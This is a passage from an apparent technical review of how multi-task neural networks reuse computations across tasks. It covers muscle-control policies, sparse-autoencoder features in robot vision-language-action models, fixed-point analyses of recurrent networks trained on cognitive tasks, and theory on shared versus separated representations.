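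The cue's role is also partly built in. When the agent seeks blue, the "red" entry is zero and its connections carry nothing, so the mask for blue can delete them without affecting performance, whatever the network has learned. Among the weights that are not connections from the cue, only about 0.3 per cent in MiniGrid and 0.2 per cent in HoloOcean are specific to one task. In MiniGrid, the masked networks generally did worse on tasks other than their own, but this would also follow from deleting the connections that carry the other cues.

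These figures suggest that the network does almost the same processing for every task and uses the cue to choose the target. It would be surprising if an agent learned to navigate separately for each colour, however, because the tasks have almost the same inputs, movements and required computations, and differ only in which colour earns reward. The rat's tasks are a harder test of reuse, since a gallop is one of the few things the corridor and the maze have in common.

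The HoloOcean result is weaker evidence than the MiniGrid result, although the mask for blue did not work consistently in MiniGrid. Liu and colleagues say that in HoloOcean the full network tended towards a poor policy that performed about equally on all the tasks, and that masking made little difference. An agent that behaves much the same whatever its target will share nearly all its weights between targets, without having learned a skill that it can direct to each of them.

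Csordás and colleagues found almost the opposite in their addition networks. However, those networks had separate inputs and outputs for each sum, whereas the navigators use the same inputs and actions for every target.

### Muscle patterns in Arnold

*Arnold* (An, Chiappa and colleagues, 2025) describes a single policy, also called Arnold, trained for 14 much more varied tasks. It controls simulated muscles in four models of human body parts. Eleven tasks use a hand with 39 muscles. Five of these involve reaching a point with a finger, two turning a pen or a die, and four rotating a pair of balls in the palm. The other three tasks are bending an elbow, moving objects with an arm and walking.

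Arnold learned mainly by imitation. For each task, an expert network supplied the correct muscle activations for the situations Arnold encountered, and training reduced the difference between Arnold's activations and the expert's. An and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to improve copies of Arnold on single tasks, and trained Arnold to imitate the improved copies. Arnold reached an average of 104.7 per cent of the original experts' performance. The same network trained by reinforcement learning alone reached 47.2 per cent.

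An and colleagues wanted to know whether the tasks share *muscle synergies*, groups of muscles that activate together in fixed proportions. They used *control-subspace inactivation*, which removes part of the muscle command while the policy is running. They recorded the 39 activations during the hand tasks, found the directions along which these varied most, and kept only the first N. If u is the policy's command and the columns of D are the N directions, the hand receives

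u′ = DDᵀu

instead. They ran this for N from 1 to 39, with 100 episodes per task, and measured how well the hand still performed. They did it once with directions calculated from each task separately and once with directions calculated from all 11 tasks together.

The policy needed relatively few directions to perform well when they came from the task itself, particularly for reaching. It needed substantially more to perform as well with directions common across tasks. The subspaces also differed far more between tasks than between Arnold and the experts on the same task. An and colleagues conclude that the synergies are largely task-specific.

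The method improves on counting the directions that explain most of the variance. An and colleagues found that this count made the commands look simpler than they were, because directions that explain little variance can still be essential for success. To check whether performance fell only because the policy had never experienced such restricted commands, they trained simpler single-task policies further inside the restricted subspaces. Further imitation changed the results little in most tasks. Reinforcement learning recovered performance with fewer directions in some tasks, such as rotating the balls, but made the policy worse in the hardest ones. The numbers found before this extra training are therefore best treated as upper limits on how many directions each task requires.

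Task-specific muscle patterns do not imply task-specific weights, as a small example shows. Suppose a controller sets each muscle's activation to

max(0, e + p − 1),

where e is the distance from the fingertip to its target, on a scale from 0 to 1, and p is 1 if the muscle pulls that finger towards the target and 0 if it does not. The weights on e and p are both 1, for every muscle and every task. With one muscle for the index finger and one for the little finger, reaching with the index finger produces the pattern (e, 0), and reaching with the little finger produces (0, e). The patterns are at right angles. Each task needs one direction and the two together need two. If the researcher keeps only the index finger's direction, the little finger receives no command at all. Control-subspace inactivation would find no transfer, although both tasks depend on exactly the same weights.

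Arnold's final step resembles this controller. The network computes 128 numbers for each muscle and converts them into an activation, using the same 128 weights and one offset for every muscle and task. Each muscle and sense also has a description built from shared elements, such as "right", "soleus", "muscle" and "length". When An and colleagues gave each task its own separate set of elements, average performance after the first stage of imitation fell from 98.2 to 68.3 per cent of the experts'. Sharing these elements across tasks clearly helped, even though the muscle patterns were specific to each task.

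The intervention acts on the muscle commands that the network outputs, so it cannot test whether the network's internal layers reuse representations. An and colleagues suggest that common strategies may exist further upstream. The tasks also share few sub-behaviours. Reaching with the middle finger and reaching with the little finger share a computation but require different muscles. A better comparison would be the same grasp in two tasks with different goals.

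Arnold's imitation training creates another difficulty, because it penalised any departure from the experts' muscle activations, and the original experts had each learned one task. If the experts had task-specific synergies, a successful imitator will too. An and colleagues trained three smaller networks, found the same synergies, and argue that spare capacity is not the cause. But a smaller network that copies the experts well has to produce much the same muscle patterns, whatever it shares internally. The check therefore rules out a large network as the reason for the different muscle patterns, but does not show whether a smaller one shares more internally.

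An agent that learns from reward can develop its own muscle synergies. In *MyoDex*, Caggiano, Dasari and Kumar (2023) trained a similar hand by reinforcement learning on 14 object-handling tasks at once. After 2,500 rounds of training, it took more than 12 synergies to reconstruct most of the muscle activity. The number was lowest at around 12,500 rounds and had risen again by 37,500. Caggiano and colleagues attribute the rise to specialisation for particular tasks. They measured synergies by variance, the method that *Arnold* found to make control look too simple, but the trend suggests that the amount of sharing can depend on when training stops.

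They then trained the policy from round 12,500 on 43 new tasks, one at a time. It solved 37 of them, compared with 22 for policies trained from scratch and 13 for a policy that had first learned to imitate 14 single-task experts. Another result makes it harder to credit shared synergies for this advantage. When they trained earlier and later versions on all 57 tasks, the version from round 2,500, whose synergies were less shared, eventually solved 56. The version from round 37,500 solved only 35, though it learned 10 almost immediately. Shared synergies may make learning faster without increasing the number of tasks a policy can eventually learn.

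Arnold also learned new tasks faster after training on others. An and colleagues trained it on ten tasks and then separately on each of the remaining four: reaching with the little finger, reaching with the middle finger, turning a pen and turning a die. It could not do any of the four without this further training, but it reached expert performance much sooner than a network that started with random weights, especially with the pen and the die. Because the further training could change every weight, the experiment does not identify what the network reused. Freezing one part of the network at a time during that training would help to locate it.

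### General and memorised features in robot policies

The newest interventions target *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most of these models are first trained on images and text, then trained mainly to imitate recorded demonstrations. They perform a wide range of tasks that share sub-behaviours, such as grasping and placing.

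Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, looked for directions of activity that mean the same thing in many tasks. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a set of directions d₁, d₂, … and approximates a layer's population vector x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where only a small number of the z values can be above zero at any moment. In the layers that process images and language in a model called π0.5, the limit was 100 out of 2,048. Each direction is a *feature*, and its z value is the strength of that feature.

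A *general* feature activates in many different episodes in response to the same kind of event, such as grasping an object, while a *memorised* feature responds to one episode, scene or narrow version of a task. Swann and colleagues labelled some features by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest from four statistics: the share of episodes in which a feature activates, how often it activates within an episode, how strongly and for how long. A grasping feature might activate briefly several times in each of many episodes, whereas a memorised one might stay active through most of a single episode.

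Most features were memorised. After training on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 tasks, Swann and colleagues classed 32 of 2,044 active features in one layer of π0.5 as general, or 1.6 per cent. After training on DROID, a collection of real robot recordings with 1,545 tasks, they classed 104 of 2,046 as general, or 5.1 per cent. Across four layers, the shares were 2.6 per cent for LIBERO and 10.8 per cent for DROID. More varied training was associated with a larger share of general features, though the two datasets differ in many ways besides the number of tasks.

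The counts are a poor measure of how much the robot's behaviour depends on general features, because a single grasping feature could matter in every task while hundreds of memorised features each matter in only one. The labels also depend on the data, and Swann and colleagues note that the classifier can label a feature with a general meaning as memorised. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) applied a similar classifier to seven robot policies and divided general features into those that reflect the current situation and those that predict what comes next. These labels are also based on activity statistics, so an intervention is needed to establish what the features do.

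Swann and colleagues steered the robot by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the layer's activity. Steering general features changed the robot's behaviour across tasks and scenes, in ways that matched the features' apparent meaning. This is better evidence than replaying a whole layer because it isolates one direction and tests it in several tasks, but it shows only that the direction can influence a movement in each task. Researchers would have to remove the direction to find out whether the robot needs it.

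*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) found that suppressing features tied to events in the robot's behaviour reduced success in two models, according to Grant, Zhao and Wang's *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026). In their own experiments, Grant and colleagues removed single features from five models. Between 28 and 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task showed no effect, depending on the model and layer. They attribute this to several features encoding the same concept. But in most layers of the part of π0.5 that generates actions, at least 40 per cent of removals cut the success rate by 50 percentage points or more.

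The success rate after removing features does not settle whether a behaviour is shared. If it stays the same, other features may be compensating for the ones removed. If it collapses, the robot may have lost one sub-behaviour or all ability to move sensibly, and we cannot tell which from the success rate alone. The decisive test would be to remove a group of grasping features found in one task and check, in another task, whether the robot still reaches for the object but fails to close its gripper properly.

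Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activity during one task, then substituted it at every time step while the robot faced another scene with another instruction. Across 1,968 simulated episodes, the robot's actions matched the recorded task more closely than the current one 99.6 per cent of the time, and it succeeded at the current task in only 2.6 per cent of episodes. Random directions of the same size had no such effect. On a real arm, activity recorded during one task made the robot perform that task in the other task's scene in all 26 trials. With the tasks swapped, this happened in 18 of 26 trials. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 trials.

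They conclude that these policies learn motor programs tied to fixed places in the workspace. If so, picking up a cup on the left and picking up a cup on the right would involve different activity, and the policy would have fewer shared motor programs than its behaviour suggests. But they made the substitution in the last two of the 18 layers that generate actions. As with the rat's last policy layer, overwriting activity so close to the output is close to replaying the motor commands, which will miss an object that has moved, whatever the earlier layers represent. Repeating the experiment layer by layer, starting from the input, would be more informative, because activity from an early layer that represents "grasp the cup" should send the arm to wherever the cup now is.

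Their comparison of two pathways in a smaller model, SmolVLA, is more relevant to reuse. SmolVLA has separate parts for understanding the scene and for generating actions. Substituting activity in the action part often sent the arm to the wrong place, with an override rate of 78.6 per cent. Substituting it in the vision and language part mostly made the robot stall, with an override rate of 25.6 per cent. In four of the five models, Grant and colleagues could also restore the choice of goal when the model was given no instruction, by editing activity on the vision and language side. This division between the parts resembles the one between the core and the policy layers in the rat.

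These policies learned from demonstrations, so they provide limited evidence about agents that learn from reward. Swann and colleagues found that fine-tuning on small robot datasets particularly encourages memorisation, and such training repeats the same recorded episodes. The rat generates its own episodes and rarely meets the same situation twice, so its network has less opportunity to memorise individual sequences. The network could still learn a separate gallop for each task, because every corridor trial gives it more practice running in corridors.

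## Networks trained on many small cognitive tasks

Neuroscientists often train networks on short tasks adapted from experiments with monkeys, such as remembering a direction or choosing the stronger of two stimuli. These networks resemble the simulated rat even less than the robot policies do, because they have no body and earn no reward. Instead, the experimenter supplies the correct output for every moment of a trial, and training reduces the squared difference between the network's output and the correct one.

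These networks are still informative because the experimenter builds the tasks from known parts. For example, two tasks might both require remembering a direction, but one requires moving towards it and the other requires moving the opposite way. A researcher knows in advance that both tasks require memory, whereas nobody knows whether running in a corridor and running in a maze require the same computation. The networks also have no body, so signals from moving legs cannot make their activity look alike in two tasks, which is the most serious alternative explanation for the rat's results.

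In 2019, neuroscientists trained a single network on 20 small cognitive tasks and measured each unit's *task variance*, or how much its activity varies across the stimuli in a task. The units formed clusters, each involved in tasks that shared a computation, and silencing a cluster impaired those tasks but not others. Driscoll and colleagues used 15 of the tasks to investigate why the effects of silencing were so selective.

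### Fixed points and mixed cues

The networks that Driscoll and colleagues describe in most detail have 128 or 256 units. Each network receives one or two stimuli, a signal to wait or respond, and a cue that identifies the current task. Each stimulus is a direction on a circle with a certain strength. The cue has one entry per task, like the underwater navigator's, so it does not show which tasks are related, and the network has to learn that from the tasks themselves. The network outputs a direction, which counts as correct if it is within 18 degrees of the target.

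Each trial consists of periods in which the inputs stay constant, such as a stimulus period, a memory period and a response period. For each period, Driscoll and colleagues searched for *fixed points*, population vectors that the network leaves unchanged or nearly unchanged from one step to the next. They then calculated how a small displacement from each fixed point would grow or shrink over successive steps. Activity returns to the fixed point if the displacement shrinks, moves away if it grows, and stays where the displacement put it if the size doesn't change.

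Different kinds of fixed point suit different computations. A fixed point that attracts activity from every direction can hold the network in a settled state. One that repels activity along a single direction can implement a decision by sending the activity to one side or the other. In a ring attractor, displacements away from the ring shrink, while displacements along it keep their size.

A network trained on MemoryPro (answer with the remembered direction) and MemoryAnti (answer with its opposite) used the same ring attractor for both tasks. Its activity in the two tasks diverged before the memory period began. While the stimulus was on, the network had two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. Changing the cue shifted the unstable point slightly, which was enough to send activity to a different stable point in each task. Activity then reached the ring at a position that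 already corresponded to the answer, so both tasks could use the same memory.

To test whether two tasks share a fixed point, Driscoll and colleagues gave the network mixtures of their cues,

u = (1 − α)u_A + αu_B,

and raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The network had never received these mixtures in training. If a fixed point moved smoothly from one task to the other and its stability stayed the same, they counted it as shared. If it jumped or changed stability, they counted the tasks as using different motifs.

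Two categorisation tasks passed this test. In one, the network had to respond if two successive stimuli fell in the same half of the circle, and in the other, if they fell in different halves. The tasks shared both the stable points that store the category and the unstable points that push activity away from the boundary between the halves.

By contrast, the DelayAnti and ReactPro tasks shared no motif. DelayAnti requires waiting for a signal and then responding in the direction opposite the stimulus, while ReactPro requires responding immediately in the direction of the stimulus. During the stimulus, the network's activity for the two tasks occupied largely separate subspaces, and the relevant fixed point jumped as the cue changed. Training one network on several tasks therefore does not always produce shared motifs. Because the two tasks differ in both the direction and the timing of the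 response, the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

The test gives stronger evidence for sharing than against it. As Driscoll and colleagues point out, a fixed point that jumps along one path between two cues might move smoothly along another, and checking every path is impractical. A smooth transition is evidence of shared dynamics but not of shared units or directions.

Networks may also differ in whether they use the same ring across task periods. Driscoll and colleagues found the same ring in the memory and response periods of MemoryPro. In *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026) examined another network trained on the 15 tasks and found a ring only when the inputs were close to those of the memory period. With the response period's inputs, activity collapsed to a single fixed point. That network may still share its memory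 ring between tasks.

### Which units take part

Driscoll and colleagues looked for the units that carry out each computation by measuring each unit's variance in every period of every task and dividing it by that unit's largest variance. A unit with a variance of 4 in the memory periods of two tasks and 0.1 in the response period of a third would have scores of 1, 1 and 0.025, which suggests that it contributes to memory in the first two tasks.

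Sorting units and task periods by similarity revealed blocks that matched the computations. For instance, one group of units varied most when the network answered from memory, and another when it answered a stimulus immediately. Three tasks had periods unlike those of any other task: ReactAnti, which requires an immediate answer in the opposite direction, and two tasks that require judging whether a pair of stimuli match.

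Driscoll and colleagues repeated the analysis with 48 combinations of design choices, including activation function, starting weights and network size, and trained three networks for each combination. They calculated a table of correlations between task periods for each network, then compared the tables. Trained networks resembled one another more than they resembled untrained networks, so the architecture and inputs cannot explain the pattern by themselves.

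In networks with the tanh activation function, the clusters of units seemed to disappear. Tanh limits activity to between −1 and 1, so units can have negative activity. Most units in these networks varied in many task periods. But the correlations between task periods were similar to those in other networks, so the same computations were still related to each other.

Motifs that might interfere with each other need directions at right angles. If units can go negative, two motifs can both use the same units, as with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Two population vectors without negative entries, however, are at right angles only if no unit is active in both. A constant offset could let motifs share units while keeping all the activity positive, but training penalised high activity, so giving each motif its own units incurs a smaller penalty.

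Two networks can therefore organise their computations in the same way even if only one has clusters of units. This fits Saha and colleagues' finding that removing directions can reveal a separation that silencing units misses. The rat's LSTM units can also take negative values, so even if silencing individual units in its policy layers had no selective effect on running, those layers might still contain a set of directions for running.

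Clusters can also form in networks closer to biology, whose units communicate through brief pulses, as neurons do. In *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks*, Pugavko, Maslennikov and Nekorkin (2023) trained such networks on 12 tasks. They describe both specialised clusters and clusters with mixed roles.

### Silencing a cluster

Driscoll and colleagues silenced clusters of units by setting their output to zero throughout a trial. When they silenced the units that varied most during delayed responses, performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the fixed points of the stimulus period hardly moved, but in the response period the ring of fixed points no longer rotated into the directions that drive the output. The network therefore processed the stimulus normally but produced incorrect responses.

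Silencing another cluster disrupted tasks that required a response in the opposite direction but left the dynamics of MemoryPro almost unchanged. Silencing others affected one of the two stimulus channels, the memory of a category, or the memory of a direction.

These experiments come close to the decisive test proposed for the rat. The same units were necessary for one computation in several tasks. Without them, the networks could still perform tasks that did not need that computation, whereas general damage would have impaired those tasks too.

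Clusters do not correspond one-to-one with motifs. The number of clusters depends on where the researcher cuts a tree of similarities, and Driscoll and colleagues call their cut-off arbitrary. They silenced two neighbouring clusters together to disrupt either kind of memory.

### Learning a task through its cue

If a network reuses motifs, it should be able to learn a new combination of them without changing the motifs. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, froze all the weights, and then trained only the connections from a new cue. In a network of 256 units, this means training 256 weights while the 65,536 recurrent weights stay fixed. The networks learned MemoryAnti and could not forget the earlier tasks, because the weights used for those had not changed.

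A more revealing comparison used networks previously trained on only two tasks. One group had learned MemoryPro and DelayAnti, which together cover the two parts of MemoryAnti, remembering a direction and reversing it. These networks learned MemoryAnti about as quickly and as well as networks trained on all the other tasks. Another group had learned MemoryPro and DelayPro, which involve memory but no reversal, and learned MemoryAnti much more slowly and less consistently. Since both groups had trained on two tasks and learned to remember, the difference probably comes from the reversal motif.

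Analysis of the fixed points supports this. After learning MemoryAnti, networks from the first group used the old reversal motif during the stimulus and the old memory motif afterwards. The slower networks also reused the memory motif but had to find a new way to reverse the direction, using the cue alone.

Driscoll and colleagues then held out each task in turn. Performance on nearly all tasks improved faster early in training than it did in a network learning the task from scratch. On the two matching tasks, which had unusual motifs, final performance was worse than with full training. ReactAnti also had an unusual motif, but networks learned it easily either way, so the lack of a ready-made motif is not always an obstacle.

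This is more direct evidence of flexibility than the results from the rat, because the frozen weights guarantee that the new task relies on old recurrent connections. However, a network can select and combine motifs by learning a cue only if it has a cue input, and the rat has none. A comparable experiment with the rat would freeze the policy layers and train only the connections that bring in the core's output while the rat learns a new task made up of familiar movements.

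### Sharing without scarcity

Merel and colleagues attribute the greater similarity between tasks in the rat's one-layer policies to limited capacity. Driscoll and colleagues conclude that limited resources do not explain the sharing in their networks, although they had expected that they might. Networks almost ten times as large, trained without noise in the inputs or the units, still shared motifs.

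This shows that networks can share without a shortage of units, though a shortage could still affect how much they share. The larger networks still used common fixed points, but they may have overlapped less in other respects. Driscoll and colleagues' standard training also penalised strong weights and high activity, which can favour economical solutions however many units are available.

Turner and Barak (2023), in *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs*, trace sharing to the order in which a network learns. They gave each task its own input and output channels, made the input and output statistics identical across tasks, and provided no task cue. The network had to respond to pulses by holding one of two values, holding a continuous value or oscillating, depending on the task. Turner and Barak trained 30 networks on pairs of tasks under two main conditions, both with one task active at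 a time. The inactive task's output did not matter in the *gated* condition but had to stay at zero in the *orthogonal* condition.

Gated networks used the same region of activity space for both tasks, even when one task required steady values and the other an oscillation. In nearly all of these networks, a linear classifier could not identify the task from the network's activity. Orthogonal networks had to keep the tasks separate, because a state that produced a non-zero output for one task could not also produce zero on that output during the other.

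Turner and Barak explain the gated result by how attractors form. Suppose two tasks each require the network to hold one of two values. At the start of training, activity fades to zero after every pulse. Training eventually makes zero unstable and creates a pair of stable states, and the recurrent connections then pull activity from both tasks toward these states. If the output weights can read the right answers from them, the error falls for both tasks and no longer drives the network to form another pair. Turner and Barak trained networks on two to six such tasks and counted the directions in which activity grew away from zero. The number rose with the number of tasks in the orthogonal condition but stayed at one in the gated condition.

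Networks do not always follow this *simplicity bias*. Turner and Barak took networks that had learned separate solutions in the orthogonal condition and continued training them in the gated condition, with added noise, but the solutions did not merge. A network's training history can therefore matter as well as its size. They also infer that separate modules may not appear unless something in the tasks or the architecture encourages them.

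The rat's training partly resembles the gated condition, since the rat does one task at a time and is not penalised for using the same activity in another. But all its tasks share one set of outputs, so activity has to differ wherever the required actions differ. The addition networks of Csordás and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the simplicity bias, because they also had separate inputs and outputs yet learned separate weights for each sum. This is possibly because adding two numbers does not require a lasting attractor that would draw the activity of both tasks together.

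*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) offers another explanation for sharing. Networks trained on many tasks in that study also developed shared continuous attractors. On this account, a representation that kept only what one task needs would fail at the others, so the network keeps the underlying variables in a form that all the tasks can use.

When a network learns motifs one after another, learning one can also temporarily increase its error on another, even if it has the capacity for both. Hazelden and Shea-Brown trained a network to settle at one of two fixed points from some starting states and to follow a repeating orbit from others. After about 8,800 training steps, the error for the fixed points dropped suddenly and the error for the orbit rose at the same moment. The network eventually learned both, so it had enough capacity. They attribute the interference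 to a single direction of change in the network's activity, which dominates learning when a new fixed point forms. This change reduces some errors together and temporarily increases others.

### Solutions that training rarely finds

If training favours attractors, their presence in many networks does not show that the tasks require them. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) looked for other solutions. They trained a reference network on a task, then trained a new one with an added penalty that increased with how well a linear formula could predict the reference network's activity from the new network's. They excluded the activity that drives the output from this comparison, since any two networks that solve the task must share it.

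For MemoryPro, they also trained 40 ordinary networks, using ten seeds at each of four initial weight scales. All 40 formed a ring attractor, but the network with the penalty did not. Its activity kept rotating during the memory period, and the direction that encoded the stored angle rotated with it. A decoder trained at one moment of the memory period could therefore fail at another, although the network still retained the angle.

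The unusual solution beat the ordinary networks on the hardest trials, which combined heavy noise with a long memory period, but did worse when the memory period was short. A further network, penalised for resembling either of the first two, did no better than the ordinary ones in any condition. So the new dynamics were not just the ring in a different form.

Qian and Pehlevan studied only single tasks. Having to solve 15 tasks at once might make such alternatives harder to find, or a network might reuse a rotating memory across tasks just as it reuses a ring. Their result still weakens any inference from artificial networks to brains. Tafazoli and colleagues found subspaces shared between tasks in monkeys, but shared subspaces could accompany either kind of memory.

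### The same activity with different causal routes

*Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (Hazelden, 2026) examines where a small disturbance spreads and whether it spreads the same way in another task. Fixed points and variance, by contrast, describe where undisturbed activity goes.

A pair of tiny networks shows why this can matter. Each has two units, x and y, which change according to

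x(t+1) = a·x(t) + c·y(t)

y(t+1) = b·y(t).

The two networks have the same basic rates at which activity grows or fades, a and b, but differ in c, which sets how strongly y affects x and is zero in one of them. If y starts at zero it stays there, so x follows the same course in both networks, and a researcher could not distinguish them from recordings of undisturbed activity. Raising y by 1 has no effect on x when c is zero, but with a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and c = 0.5, it raises x by 0.5 after one step, 0.7 after two and about 0.76 after three.

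In a trained network, the task can change these routes without changing any weights. It affects which units operate where their activation function is flat, and those units pass on almost none of a small change in their input. Hazelden uses a matrix J(t) to describe how changes spread. It gives the effect of a small change in each unit at time t on every unit one step later. Multiplying these matrices over successive steps gives the effect at any later time. The full collection of these effects is the *Green's operator*.

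Hazelden computed summaries of this operator for a 256-unit network trained on Driscoll and colleagues' 15 tasks. Training changed how the network responded to disturbances in ways that suited each task. After training, 35 per cent of the measured response reached far across the trial in MemoryPro, compared with 1.7 per cent in ReactPro, which requires an immediate answer. Before training, the figure was about 0.05 per cent for both.

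He then tested whether similarity between these summaries could recover the known groups of related computations. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of task conditions from the same group is rated more similar than a pair from different groups. Random ratings would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

| Basis for comparing tasks | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Task variance | 0.941 |
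| Response to disturbances | 0.920 |
| Covariance of the units' activity | 0.852 |
| Rate at which disturbances grow or fade locally | 0.785 |

The response to disturbances recovers the known groups better than covariance does, but slightly less well than the simpler task variance. Task variance may have some advantage because the groups come from earlier work that used it on the same tasks. Part of every score could also reflect timing, since memory periods tend to resemble each other whatever the network computes in them. When Hazelden shuffled the group labels but preserved the type of period, the response to disturbances still scored 0.812 on average. The evidence for shared computations is therefore the gap between 0.812 and 0.920, which is much smaller than the gap between 0.5 and 0.920 but still larger than chance would readily produce (p = 0.0002).

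The two categorisation tasks shared fixed points in Driscoll and colleagues' network. Hazelden found that disturbances could grow by nearly the same amount in both tasks but spread in substantially different directions. A network might therefore settle into the same states in two tasks but respond differently to disturbances along the way. Whether the tasks "share dynamics" would then depend on which property the researcher measures.

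The analysis could help with the rat, where activity in the policy layers might look similar even when the causal routes differ. A researcher could nudge each unit during matched strides in the corridor and the maze, and compare the effects on later activity and on the legs. However, a nudge that moves a leg also changes the rat's sensory input, which then affects the network. Running the test once with the recorded body signals held fixed, and once with the rat free to move, would separate the network's internal routes from those that pass through the body.

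The method describes only the effects of small disturbances, and the way it groups tasks varies between trained networks. Memory for continuous values and the integration of stimuli were among the most stable groups. In Hazelden's main network, tasks with similar responses to disturbances also tended to push the weights in similar directions during training. However, this relationship added nothing distinctive once he accounted for task variance, and he does not claim that the measure predicts whether one task will help or hinder another.

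## How the overlap between tasks shapes what is shared

A network can learn two tasks with the same units if both tasks push its weights in the same direction. If the tasks push the weights in opposite directions, the network needs some way to keep the tasks separate. Even a network with a single unit can show both cases.

### One unit, two tasks

Suppose the unit receives an input of 1 through a weight w, so its activity is w. A readout weight r multiplies this activity to give the output, y = rw, and the error for a target t is ½(y − t)². The *gradient*, the slope of the error with respect to w, is r(y − t), and training moves w in the opposite direction. If w starts at 0, the output is also 0 and the gradient is −rt.

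| Readouts for tasks A and B | Targets | Gradients | Result of training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | +1 and +1 | −1 and −1, which add | w rises to 1 and solves both tasks |
| 1 and 1 | +1 and −1 | −1 and +1, which cancel | w stays at 0 and solves neither |
| 1 and −1 | +1 and −1 | −1 and −1, which add | w rises to 1 and solves both tasks |

When the targets conflict and the readouts are the same, the total error is w² + 1, so training cannot improve on w = 0. Giving task B a readout of −1 removes the conflict, because the unit can then represent the input identically in both tasks while their outputs remain opposite. A task-specific readout can therefore preserve a shared representation.

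The simulated rat has no task-specific outputs, so its network has to resolve such conflicts before the output layer. For example, one unit can be active only in task A and another only in task B. Their weights can then go to 1 and −1 without conflict, which amounts to a separate solution for each task. Galloping requires much the same actions in a corridor and a maze, so the gradients for galloping should mostly agree.

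Tasks can also partly agree. With both readouts at 1 and targets of 1 and 0.8, the gradients add at first, then cancel when w reaches 0.9, which is slightly wrong for both tasks. If the network instead learns task A first, w ends at 1. Because both tasks use this weight, task B then starts only 0.2 away from its solution, compared with 0.8 for an untrained unit, but moving w there raises the error on task A from 0 to 0.02.

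Borsa, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2016), in *Learning Shared Representations for Value Functions in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, built task-specific readouts into an agent that moved around four connected rooms. Each task had a different goal location, so the tasks shared their layout and movements but not their rewards. The agent estimated the value of action a in state s for task t as

Q_t(s, a) = (w_t + v_t U) Φ(s, a),

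where Φ is a list of features, U combines them into a smaller set that all tasks share, v_t is the task's readout from that set, and w_t is a correction for that task alone. A penalty kept most entries of w_t at zero. Borsa and colleagues report that learning the tasks jointly gave better policies and reduced the experience needed for each one. Because they imposed the shared features, the result is evidence that sharing helps, but not that a network would arrive at it unprompted.

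### When training produces common variables

Networks trained on many tasks can develop variables that all the tasks use, and *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* proves that under some conditions they must. The theorem concerns a network that answers several yes-or-no questions about the same noisy input. The input depends on D hidden quantities, such as the amounts of food and water available, and each question is about which side of a straight boundary these quantities fall on. The theorem assumes that the network gives the correct probability for every answer.

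If a network answers at least D yes-or-no questions about D quantities, and the questions' boundaries face in enough different directions to span the space, it must encode an estimate of all D quantities. A probability near 50 per cent means that the estimate lies close to a question's boundary, while one near 100 per cent means that it lies far to one side, so each probability gives a distance from the boundary. With two quantities, the boundaries are lines, and the distances from two lines that are not parallel fix a point. Noise is necessary because without it every answer would be a certain yes or no, which gives the side but not the distance.

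With the usual S-shaped output functions, a linear formula can recover the estimate from the network's activity. The theorem also guarantees that the quantities lie along perpendicular directions if the boundaries are random and there are many more questions than quantities. These directions correspond to different quantities rather than to different tasks, since every task uses the same estimate.

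Each question has its own output, so two tasks can require opposite answers without conflict, as in the one-unit network with separate readouts. The theorem does not cover an agent like the rat, which performs its tasks one at a time with the same body.

### When training separates the tasks

In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) studied two tasks with the same possible answers. People saw pictures of trees and decided whether to plant each one. The right answer depended on how leafy the tree was in one context and on how many branches it had in the other, so a leafy tree with few branches could require opposite answers.

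In a simplified version of the task, the answer depended on a blob's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other, and a cue identified the context. Networks that started with small random weights learned to represent mainly the relevant position in each context, using perpendicular directions for the two contexts. Networks that started with large random weights represented both positions in both contexts, in a grid that resembled the input.

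Researchers call these the *rich* and *lazy* regimes. In the lazy regime, large initial weights already produce many random combinations of the inputs, so training can solve the tasks mostly by adjusting the readout. In the rich regime, small initial weights provide little to read out, so training has to build useful features. The lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but the rich ones were more robust to noisy inputs. Rich networks kept full accuracy with only three of the main directions of activity, whereas lazy ones needed eight.

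A pair of units can illustrate how the rich networks separated the tasks. Let x and y be the blob's horizontal and vertical positions, each between −1 and 1, and let the units' activities be

max(0, x + c) and max(0, y − c),

where the cue sets c to 1 in task A and −1 in task B. The activities are (x + 1, 0) in task A and (0, y + 1) in task B. Adding them and subtracting 1 gives x in task A and y in task B, so a single output can serve both tasks. Each unit falls silent when its information would be irrelevant.

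Up to about 60 per cent of the units in the rich networks responded in only one task. When Flesch and colleagues silenced these units, accuracy fell to about 70 per cent, while silencing units whose responses did not depend on context had no effect. Silencing the units for one task impaired only that task. This double dissociation is expected if the networks solve the tasks separately, and it arose without any restriction on which units each task could use.

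The human results resembled those of the rich networks. Accuracy among the 32 participants rose from 64 per cent before training to 88 per cent in the brain scanner. Activity in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex best matched the model with relevant features at right angles, whereas activity in early visual areas mainly reflected branch density in both contexts. People whose prefrontal and parietal activity fitted the right-angle model better also followed the two correct rules more closely, though the correlations were modest (0.27 to 0.38).

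### Faster learning at the price of interference

Tasks can also interfere when a network has to do them at the same time. Musslick, Saxe and colleagues ask in *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures* why a brain would share representations if sharing makes multitasking harder. They answer that sharing speeds up learning.

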